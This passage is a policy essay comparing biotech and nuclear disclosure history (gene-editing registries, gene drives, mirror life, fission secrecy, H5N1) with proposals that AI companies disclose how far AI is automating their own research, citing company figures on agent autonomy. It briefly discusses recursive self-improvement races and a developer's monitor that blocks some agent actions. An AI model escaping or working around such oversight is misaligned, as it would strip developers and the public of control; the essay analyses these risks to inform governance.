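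A two-year consultation would also be too long. The coding agent went from four hours of work to three days in six months, so the company would have replaced it long before the consultation ended. Dario Amodei has reportedly proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, which suits the pace of AI better. A wait that short is useful only if the company announces the model at the start and someone is ready to examine it immediately.

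A company could give notice of a deliberate change in how it works, such as letting agents choose their own experiments. Companies don't currently need government approval for such a change, so the notice would have to come from the company. There would be no equivalent of the Russian ministry unless a legislature created one.

### A registry and a place to report

WHO set up a committee on genome editing in December 2018, weeks after the births of the gene-edited twins became public. The committee's work led to a registry and a reporting channel.

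The registry began as a pilot in August 2019. It collects entries from existing clinical trial databases and shows the public which trials involve editing human genes. In 2021 the committee recommended that every trial have ethics approval before it is listed, and that a small group of experts check the entries and flag any that cause concern. It also wanted a second registry for laboratory research on human embryos and the reproductive cells that researchers use to make them. This would cover much of the work that Lander and colleagues had not proposed to restrict, and would let outsiders see that a line of research was nearing clinical use before anybody planned a trial.

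Registries can mislead people. WHO describes clinics that listed unproven stem-cell treatments as trials, apparently to look respectable, and so attracted desperate patients. *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reported that the committee also conceded that making studies public would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists. He Jiankui posted a description of his trial in an official Chinese registry without telling his publicist, and the journalist Antonio Regalado found it there. The twins had already been born, so the discovery came too late to serve as a warning, but He lost control of the timing of the announcement, which he had planned to make a month or two later together with a published paper.

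Medical researchers register trials largely because leading journals will not publish unregistered ones and some regulators require registration. An AI company can sell a model without publishing in a journal. It may also run thousands of experiments a week, too many for a public list to be readable. A registry for automated AI research would do better to list a few standard facts about each company, updated every month or so, such as the longest research task its agents have completed and how often people had to step in. The coding-agent team's three days would be one of these figures. The registry could also help add up the small contributions of many groups, which no single author can do. Companies might advertise their listing as official approval, as the stem-cell clinics did, so the registry would need to state clearly that it does not endorse the companies it lists.

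WHO's second mechanism would let people report concerns about someone else's work. The committee found no evident way to report troubling genome editing at the global level. It recommended a confidential channel with clear reporting steps, transparent investigations and protection for those who report. WHO would at first receive the concerns and pass them to whichever regulator, academy, journal or funder could act. The committee preferred the term "speaking up" to "whistleblowing". The Nuffield Council on Bioethics called both the registry and the reporting system important practical recommendations, though it thought the accompanying governance framework was more a selection of useful approaches than a framework.

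The channel was meant to cover research that might be illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe. The coding agent's three days of experiments break no law and cause no accident, and people disagree about whether they are unethical. But they could count as unregistered if companies had to register certain results. An employee or tester could then report a missing entry without first deciding whether automated AI research is dangerous, so their judgement would be much easier than the one Porteus faced.

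### Announcing gene drives before building one

A *gene drive* is a piece of DNA that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the organism. CRISPR makes gene drives fairly simple to build in principle. A scientist inserts the instructions for the CRISPR cutting tool into one chromosome. In each offspring that inherits it, the tool cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive. The offspring then passes the drive to nearly all of its young. A drive could make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria, or wipe out a species. It could also escape from a laboratory and cross borders.

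In July 2014 the biologist Kevin Esvelt, then at Harvard, and three colleagues described CRISPR gene drives in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*. On the same day Kenneth Oye, Esvelt and others published *Regulating gene drives* in Science, in which they called for public discussion and pointed out gaps in American regulation. None of them had yet demonstrated a working CRISPR drive, because they wanted regulators and the public to consider the technique first. They proposed safeguards, such as a second drive that could overwrite an unwanted one.

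Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, at the University of California, San Diego, wanted only a faster way to give laboratory fruit flies a mutation on both copies of a chromosome, and they independently built an insertion that copied itself. *The mutagenic chain reaction*, published in March 2015, reported that the insertion passed to about 97% of offspring. Their experiment was an almost pure example of adjacent work, since a tool for fly genetics turned out to be a gene drive. The paper appeared only eight months after the warning. If Esvelt's group had kept quiet, Gantz and Bier would still have built a gene drive at about the same time, but with no prior discussion of how to contain one. That August, researchers from both groups joined others in *Science* to recommend that laboratories use several kinds of containment at once.

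In *Gene editing can drive science to openness* (2016), Esvelt argued that scientists should go further and, before starting an experiment, tell the people whose environment it might alter. In most of science, a researcher who keeps her plans private mainly risks wasting her own time, but a mistake in one gene drive laboratory could affect people who had never heard of the work and so had no chance to object or point out a flaw. Secrecy also means that several teams may repeat the same dangerous step.

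He tried this himself. His group wanted to engineer mice that would not spread Lyme disease, and it consulted residents of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts, before making any. The residents preferred mice containing only mouse DNA, so the scientists adjusted their plans. This project did not use a self-spreading drive, and two islands are far easier to consult than a continent. But the residents changed the research, which almost nobody did in the cloning disputes.

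One objection is that a scientist who announces her plans invites rivals to do the work first. Esvelt agrees that one laboratory can hardly announce its plans alone, and wants funders, journals and patent holders to require it of everyone in the field. Another objection is that early publicity gives opponents longer to stop useful work. Gene drives could help control malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year, but in 2016 more than 160 organisations called for a moratorium on them. Governments did not adopt one. In 2018 the parties to the UN biodiversity treaty instead asked for caution and for the consent of affected communities.

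People also worry that describing a dangerous technique helps someone use it. The 2014 papers disclosed a good deal about the method as well as where the research was heading. Esvelt has defended this on the grounds that a gene drive spreads only over generations, shows up in DNA sequencing and can be countered with another drive. His reasoning applies to gene drives, not to dangerous techniques in general.

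Early statements can also be wrong. In 2014 Esvelt openly suggested using standard gene drives for conservation. By 2017 his modelling with colleagues indicated that even a small release might spread very widely, and he said publicly that his suggestion had been a mistake. Because he had made it openly, other scientists knew what he was withdrawing.

Esvelt's reasoning fits automated AI research quite well, since that research would affect people far outside the company that started it. His rule fits less well because it depends on researchers having a plan. The coding-agent team, like Gantz and Bier, was trying to build a better tool and could have announced only that. An AI version would need to require notice of plans from companies that intend to automate research, and prompt notice of results from everyone else. The fear of helping rivals would also be more serious. An AI company that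 loses a race may lose customers, while a biologist may lose credit for a discovery, so a single company has even less reason than a single laboratory to disclose first.

### Mirror life and the argument about precursors

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth mostly uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed DNA. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and these mirror molecules could be useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly and tends not to mount a strong immune response to them. A bacterium built entirely from mirror molecules might share these properties, which could let it evade immune systems and the predators that normally keep bacteria in check.

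In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Esvelt, published an article in *Science* warning against creating mirror organisms, along with a 299-page technical report. Kate Adamala, the article's first author, had previously worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several others had also regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

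They estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away, and they wanted nobody to try to make it unless evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to slides from a National Academies workshop, they also thought that work on mirror molecules for medicine and on ordinary synthetic cells should continue, that scientists should study the risks openly, and that people should consider how to govern the technologies that come before mirror life.

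This was trajectory disclosure by people who could have continued the research. Unlike the news about Dolly, it came early enough for others to act on it. Participants in a 2025 conference at Asilomar, in California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Several philanthropic funders have refused to pay for research aimed at mirror organisms, according to Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*. In 2026 the UN's scientific advisers called for clear "red lines" but judged the risks of mirror molecules to be low, according to United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*. That July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life anywhere, according to kz24.news' *Опасность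 зеркальной жизни*.

The synthetic biologist John Glass says in Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be bad. But scientists disagree about which steps towards it should stop, and the best example is the mirror-image ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would make mirror proteins, which chemists now have to assemble piece by piece. Ting Zhu's group at Westlake University in China took nearly four years to make one fragment about 470 amino acids long.

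One obvious reason to stop before building a mirror ribosome is that it would make mirror proteins quickly. A mirror cell would need a great many of these proteins, and the difficulty of making them is one of the main obstacles to building one. The ribosome would reduce that difficulty for everyone, including anyone who wanted to build the cell.

Zhu, who has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, argues in a Nature commentary that limits on such research would be premature (Zhu, 2025). He expects his ribosome to take several more years, and even then it would make only small proteins of around 300 amino acids. A living cell also needs membranes, complex sugars and hundreds or thousands of other components, many of them not yet characterised. Nobody can yet assemble a self-replicating cell even from natural parts. But a mirror ribosome could greatly speed up the search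 for drugs, and mirror enzymes might break down plastic waste.

Zhu also questions how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. Some sugars in living cells are less uniformly one-handed than proteins, so a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror molecules do. This raises doubt about the danger but gives little assurance of safety, because nobody can test it without something close to the organism itself. He compares an early ban to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. But a bacterium that had spread through the world's soils could not be switched off, as a dangerous electrical system can.

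Zhu's most useful suggestion is that governments wait to make rules about mirror organisms until somebody assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts. He argues that a mirror cell would be so much harder to build that there would still be time to regulate it. Scientists could recognise when this checkpoint had been reached, but research on mirror components would continue in the meantime. BBC Science Focus reports that some experts worry about progress in the two fields combining. If chemists already had a good mirror ribosome when somebody built the ordinary cell, the delay that Zhu counts on might be much shorter.

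Soon after Zhu's commentary appeared in September 2025, a National Academies workshop discussed how to map the precursor technologies and find clear lines that would protect beneficial research. The dispute continued in 2026. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed a moratorium. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists still campaigning for a ban or heavy restrictions.

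A moratorium on mirror bacteria alone looks sensible, because most of the promised benefits come from mirror molecules and very little would be lost. Whether to include the mirror ribosome is harder to decide. Zhu's estimates suggest that a few more years of work on it would not put a mirror cell within easy reach. They also suggest that his group should publicly report its progress, including how large a protein its ribosome can make, so that others can tell when the estimates are no longer reassuring.

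AI researchers could copy the 2024 warning more easily than the restraint that went with it. Adamala and her colleagues gave up a distant scientific goal with little money behind it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked governments for a way to slow down, but their companies still had products to sell and rivals to beat. A checkpoint like Zhu's would also have to come earlier in AI. A mirror cell would still be very difficult to make after someone had built an ordinary one. But if regulators waited until an AI agent could do a whole research project on small, cheap models, its developer might need only more computers to let it work on large ones.

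### How AI differs from biotechnology

Heritable editing crosses a clear threshold when someone transfers an embryo to a uterus, and a gene drive crosses one when someone releases an organism. An AI agent that needs slightly less help each month crosses no such threshold, but regulators can choose one even where none occurs naturally. Many countries stop research on human embryos at 14 days, for example. An embryo on day 15 is not very different from one on day 13, but the rule has worked because scientists can count days. A rule for AI could similarly set a threshold in hours of research between human interventions, although this would be easier to manipulate than a count of days because a company can change how often its staff intervene.

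There is also no moral agreement on AI like that on edited babies and mirror bacteria. Because of that agreement, scientists could condemn He Jiankui within hours, and China could later imprison him. It would be much harder to condemn a company for automating AI research while the American president promises to encourage superintelligence. But a duty to disclose needs less agreement. Esvelt announced gene drives in 2014 partly because there was no consensus on them.

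Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo requires a fertility clinic, and in many countries clinics need a licence. Licensing did not prevent the births in China, where a hospital's ethics committee appeared to have approved the trial. The hospital later said it suspected forged signatures. Scientists can also move their work abroad. He Jiankui asked an American consultant about finding investors for "genetic medical tourism", possibly in Thailand, and WHO recommended that countries without any policy on genome editing should not host the research. The most capable AI models need very large data centres, which are harder to hide or move than a clinic, so a government that wants to oversee AI has an easier task in that respect. But developers do not generally need a licence to train a model, and running an existing agent takes much less computing than training a new one.

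Funders have more power over research in biology than in AI. A foundation that refuses to support mirror organisms may end a project, because a university laboratory usually has no other way to pay for it. Patent holders can also set limits. The Broad Institute, which holds important CRISPR patents, told WHO's committee that it does not license them for editing human embryos in the clinic. Large AI companies pay for research out of sales and investment, and their investors want the research to succeed. Suppliers of chips and computing power have the most similar control over AI research, but they too earn more when AI companies grow.

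Academic biologists eventually publish, because that is how they get credit. Even He Jiankui, who wanted to reveal his work later and on his own terms, was preparing a paper and had promised the story to a reporter. A company that has learned how to automate AI research may gain most by never announcing it, because the secret is worth more to the company than the credit. Customers would see only that its models were improving quickly.

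Speed is probably the largest difference between biotechnology and AI. Biologists took 21 years to get from a cloned sheep to a cloned monkey, and the scientists who warned about mirror life thought they had at least ten years. An annual report or a two-year consultation can still be useful on that timescale. *Biological risk from the mirror world* puts mirror life decades away on the present course, but explicitly leaves aside the possibility that AI will speed up biology. AI could also speed up AI research, so people may have the least time to respond to the most important results.

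Many people who want to restrain AI treat the taboo on human cloning as a model. In its 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems, and listed human cloning and heritable gene editing among technologies that society had paused. The researcher Katja Grace made a fuller argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), noting that countries have barely pursued genetic changes to human beings, even though they have no explicit agreement against it and such changes might make them more competitive. If she is right, the prospect of gain does not make a race inevitable.

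Others think that technologies will be developed whatever people say about them. MIT Technology Review described a gene-edited birth as inevitable once the tools existed, and predicted that someone would do it again. Amodei, who takes the dangers of AI seriously, has called a pause infeasible. Zhu argues against limits on mirror biology because, if remote risks justified them, such risks would also justify limits on computer science. Many people who signed statements against superintelligence would accept limits on computer science for that reason.

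The doubters are right that cloning was easy to give up, whereas businesses already pay large sums for AI that writes software. Grace's example of genetic enhancement is harder for them to dismiss, since many people might want healthier or cleverer children. Still, edited children would take decades to make a country more competitive, while a better AI model can help a company within weeks.

The cloning taboo also depends on people finding out when somebody breaks it. A cloned child would have a birth certificate and DNA that anyone could compare with the original's. Outsiders cannot check a company's internal research in that way, so a company could automate most of that research without any public sign. People could not enforce a taboo on automated AI research unless companies had to disclose how much of their research AI was doing.

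## When does announcing a trajectory do harm?

A company that tells the public how much of its research AI is doing also tells its rivals. They might learn that a goal they had thought distant is within reach, or become alarmed and move faster. Somebody might misuse what the company reveals. The company might also exaggerate to attract investors or influence legislators. A duty to announce is much easier to defend if these harms come only from publishing the method.

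Apart from exaggeration, these are *information hazards*, which Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as risks that arise from spreading true information. The paper separates *data hazards*, where specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from *idea hazards*, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible makes it more likely that somebody else will succeed. Disclosing a method mostly creates data hazards, but disclosing a trajectory can create idea hazards, so an announcement can do harm even if the method stays secret.

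### Showing rivals that a goal is reachable

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, heard that researchers in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. Szilard had worried about this since 1933. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard proposed secrecy to him.

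On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart shows in *Scientists with a secret* how weak this request looked in Paris. The letter said that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

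Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and asked their journal to hold their papers. Szilard's friends then proposed a pact. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in four countries would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, who doubted that it would work. Joliot's group refused. They thought a bomb was many years away, they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and they could hardly believe that everyone would keep a pact proposed by two refugees. Secrecy also seemed too late, because an American news service had wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had announced the group's result.

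On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and in Germany three scientists wrote to the authorities in two separate letters. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

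The estimate did not explain how to build a bomb. Nobody had yet seriously considered obtaining enough uranium-235 or plutonium, the only materials that would work. The letter writers seem to have responded to the news that a chain reaction was a real possibility, so the harm came from something very close to disclosing a trajectory.

Technical details mattered too. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon would not work, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. In June 1940 two researchers at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium. They were studying new elements and had not seen the connection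 with bombs, so they disclosed part of a method without knowing the trajectory.

OpenAI has publicly named automated AI research as a goal, so the possibility is no longer secret in the way that the nuclear chain reaction was. Rivals would learn less from hearing that somebody is getting closer than from hearing what worked. If the coding-agent team announced that an agent trained only on software jobs can now run three-day AI experiments, the training detail would be the useful clue. Officials wouldn't need that detail, at least in the public version. But the three-day figure might still lead a competitor to spend heavily on long-running agents when it had been unsure whether to do so.

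### Speeding up a race

Some people could benefit from faster AI progress. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom notes that almost 1% of people die each year, so anyone who cares mainly about people alive today and expects superintelligence to extend their lives has reason to want it early. He worries more about close competition between AI developers than about the speed of progress.

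Publishing algorithms and code brings competitors closer together, because they then differ mainly in computing power and data. Suppose that making a finished AI safe takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can wait that long, but one with a month's lead would lose it to a less careful competitor. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower. Bostrom grants that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI, but he thinks losing the option to pause is an important drawback.

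He judges openness about capabilities differently. It helps governments and the public foresee what is coming and prepare for it, and they can do this by knowing a project's plans and capabilities without its technical details. That is a good argument for trajectory disclosure. However, he adds that in some models even this openness makes racing worse.

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. In their model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Suppose two companies each think losing would be as bad as a disaster. If the leader knows it is 0.8 ahead, it can choose a safety level of almost 0.8 and still be sure of winning,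 which leaves about a 20% chance of disaster. If it knows it is only 0.1 ahead, it can be sure of winning only with a safety level below 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to about 90%. A company that doesn't know the gap can't tell how much safety it would have to give up to win, or whether giving it up would make any difference.

In this model the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* relaxes that assumption and finds that companies compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they discover they are close. Public information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous only when the race is highly *decisive*, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. When luck matters more, companies gain less by cutting corners, and publishing capabilities can make the race safer.

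People who fear recursive self-improvement (RSI) have a reason to be wary of disclosure. If AI systems that improve AI systems can turn a small lead into an enormous one, the race is decisive, and announcing that two companies are nearly level could be dangerous. But that danger depends on rivals not already knowing how close they are. In practice, AI companies learn a good deal from employees who change jobs and from using one another's products, so legislators would probably learn more from a public announcement than competitors would.

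Secrecy can also speed up a race. American scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany was ahead, and they learned only late in the war that the German programme was far from producing a weapon. An AI company that cannot see its rivals' progress may likewise assume that they are ahead.

### Helping people who would misuse the result

Publishing research can help people misuse it, and it can help others stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines which effect is larger. Attackers gain only if they can apply the knowledge and would not have found it anyway. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if the publication tells them something new, enough of them work on a defence,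 a good defence exists, and it can reach the people who need it at a reasonable cost.

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Knowledge of nuclear engineering favours attackers even more, because a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against a bomb.

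Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that, like flaws in physical locks, are hard to fix. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Programs that detect AI output are of limited help, because attackers can use them to find output that escapes detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately leave out other benefits of publication, including public control over science.

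They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. A team that applied this test to its method might withhold the method, but it would probably want every company to report its progress, since it would then learn about its rivals too.

Different parts of a publication help different people. The trained model is most useful to those who cannot afford to train one, the code to those who could not write it, and the scientific insight to experts who had nearly reached it themselves. The coding-agent team's announcement of three-day experiments includes neither the model nor the code, and hardly any of the insight, so a criminal could do nothing with it. It might help a few rival developers, but a regulator could watch a group that small. Defenders can start preparing as soon as they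 know about the danger.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was also about publishing methods. The virus had killed more than half of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so even those who favoured redaction wanted the trajectory disclosed.

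The plan depended on giving the missing details privately to scientists who needed them, for example to look for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. Experts who met at the WHO in February 2012 concluded that one could not be set up quickly, and preferred full publication after a delay. In March the board considered revised papers and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Most members now thought that the details would not immediately help someone do harm and would improve surveillance. Both papers appeared in full, one that spring and the other that summer. The six dissenters may have been right, because nobody could measure the risk the board was judging.

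OpenAI tried something similar in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text. It described the model publicly but kept back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. It then released them in stages, borrowing a term from computer security to call this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". Before it had finished, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same, and a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, arguing that defenders needed to study such a model.

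OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its research partners had found that people thought the model's writing fairly credible, and its own detector recognised about 95% of the text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In 2024 it reported stopping five covert influence campaigns that had used its much later models, though none seemed to have gained a large audience by using them. The fear of misuse was therefore reasonable but early. Nobody can tell whether the nine-month delay prevented any misuse or whether GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing.

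### Exaggerating to attract money or influence

Exaggeration is the one harm that announcing a trajectory causes more readily than publishing a method. Others can repeat a published method and expose a false claim, but they mostly have to trust a company that announces only its progress. Some researchers complained of exaggeration in the case of GPT-2. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite a critic who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

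People now make the same charge about warnings of RSI. They have a point about the incentives, because a warning that AI may soon improve itself is also an advertisement for the AI. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, as saying that RSI is becoming the central reason to invest in AI. He conceded that current revenue does not yet support the spending.

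Companies have published qualifications that weaken their own impressive claims, which suggests that their warnings are not only marketing. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own research, which 吕 summarises. Claude, its AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of the work while a person sets a broad goal and supervises. Those figures would please an investor, but Anthropic also reported that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous, that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective, and that comparisons between companies would need common methods and outside checks. It disclosed that safety research received only about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July, which reflects poorly on a company that presents itself as careful.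 OpenAI likewise claimed to have built an automated research intern but admitted that people often have to step in on tasks longer than four hours.

The companies' actions are harder to interpret. Anthropic checks its agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 20,000. This could suggest that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, but a company that had invented the danger for publicity would also need such checks to stop ordinary mistakes. Amodei's proposed speed limit on RSI would constrain Anthropic, but it would also constrain competitors, and a leading company might welcome a rule that kept others from overtaking it.

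On this evidence, marketing alone does not explain the warnings, but nobody can rule it out as one motive, since a sincere warning can also be profitable. It is more useful to ask whether the figures are right. Anthropic measured its own work, so a duty to announce should include outside checks and penalise inflated claims as well as silence.

There is little evidence that announced goals change what rivals do. 吕 argues that Anthropic's figures put pressure on OpenAI and others, since a company that publishes nothing may now appear to be hiding something. This is plausible, but the article gives no example of a company that changed course. OpenAI announced its research intern in early September, Anthropic published its figures on the 17th, and the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu described a similar loop of models improving their own systems at about the same time. They may have been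 responding to one another or have reached the same stage at the same time. In the clearer examples, the German scientists of 1939 and the students who copied GPT-2 responded to a result that somebody had already achieved.

### Ways to reduce the harm, and what they cost

A company could tell a government in confidence, as some proposed laws would require. Szilard did this after the pact failed. According to *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he proposed and drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German nuclear research and urged an American effort. The warning reached Roosevelt without informing Berlin, but the resulting committee did very little at first. When Szilard asked it to organise secrecy in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. The government eventually built the bomb, and officials who hear privately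 that automated AI research is close might also decide to develop it first, without voters having a chance to object.

Delay is most useful when somebody uses the time. In computer security, researchers often wait about a month before publishing a flaw, while the software's maker prepares a fix. Nobody would be preparing a comparable fix for RSI, so delaying the coding-agent team's method would mainly preserve the company's lead. That lead might still be worth having if the company would use it to be careful. Delaying the announcement is harder to justify, because the agent is improving so fast that the news would be badly out of date after six months. Researchers also lose credit when they delay. Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra for what they could not publish, and his friends' pact would have included a record of who was first.

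Rivals can learn almost nothing about which change in training worked from aggregate figures such as Anthropic's 26%. But aggregation can also hide important news. If one team in a hundred had an agent that could work for three days, the company's average might barely change. A company would do better to publish the longest task its agents have completed alongside the average, and leave out how it trained them.

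The remaining possibility is a trusted intermediary that sees everything and decides what to release. American physicists created one in June 1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, on his own initiative, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee circulated the papers by mail, let the harmless ones through and held back the rest. Within weeks it had imposed complete censorship on American fission research without government help. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has suggested expert panels to review AI papers, with a record of those they reject. Such a panel could also stop companies from using the fear of misuse as an excuse to keep valuable discoveries to themselves, a danger Whittlestone and Ovadya raise.

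Breit had advantages that an AI panel would lack. France was falling as he wrote his letters, and physicists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier now felt almost at war. AI companies have no common enemy, and each would worry that the panel might leak its secrets to the others. The H5N1 dispute suggests that an intermediary has to exist before anyone needs it. It should also have a deadline for publishing what it withholds. Breit told the journal editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. An AI panel could promise the same for methods, but it should release the basic figures on progress within weeks, because the public needs them and they help rivals least.

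## What do frontier AI developers disclose voluntarily?

Frontier developers already publish some of the figures that a duty of trajectory disclosure would require. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Evidence of that has to come from inside the companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says the supply of this evidence depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases". These releases became much more detailed in the autumn of 2026.

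### Announced goals

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said that OpenAI might "totally fail", but that being open about the plan was in the public interest because of its potential impact. This is about as early as trajectory disclosure can come, and the dates let anyone check later whether the company was on schedule.

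A developer's target date is less useful to legislators preparing for it if the goal changes. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research in tandem with its staff. In September OpenAI again described the goal as an automated AI researcher. If AI were doing 40% of the research by March 2028, with people closely involved, OpenAI would have met the June version of the goal but arguably not the original one.

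OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that it had met its intern goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set this goal, defined it and judged its own success. The definition measures a task by how long a person would need, not how long an agent runs. The coding-agent team knows that its agent worked for three days, but a good researcher might have answered the same question in one day or in ten. The team would have to estimate the researcher's time before anyone could compare its result with OpenAI's.

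The company's reason for publishing resembles the argument from consent. The company says people need to understand "the likely future trajectory of frontier AI" to have a meaningful voice in how AI develops, and that information about risks and incidents is not enough. It also says that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely, and that it should not necessarily pursue rapid RSI.

### OpenAI's measurements

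By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 *agent-workdays* for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so 3.1 is roughly the ratio the company would get if each researcher kept one agent running around the clock. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the staff's total working time. The measure shows how quickly researchers took up the agents but not how useful the agents' work was, since eight hours spent on a hopeless idea count as much as eight hours spent finding a better way to train models.

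OpenAI also reported how much computing its researchers used on coding agents, valued at the prices it charges customers. The median researcher was using more than $600 a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. By October these figures had risen to $2,400 and $23,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update in November. These figures also measure research inputs rather than results.

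The most informative figures are the success rates. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long tasks that researchers had given to agents would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agents succeeded. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Its November update estimated that, between March and October, the success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

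The success rates varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

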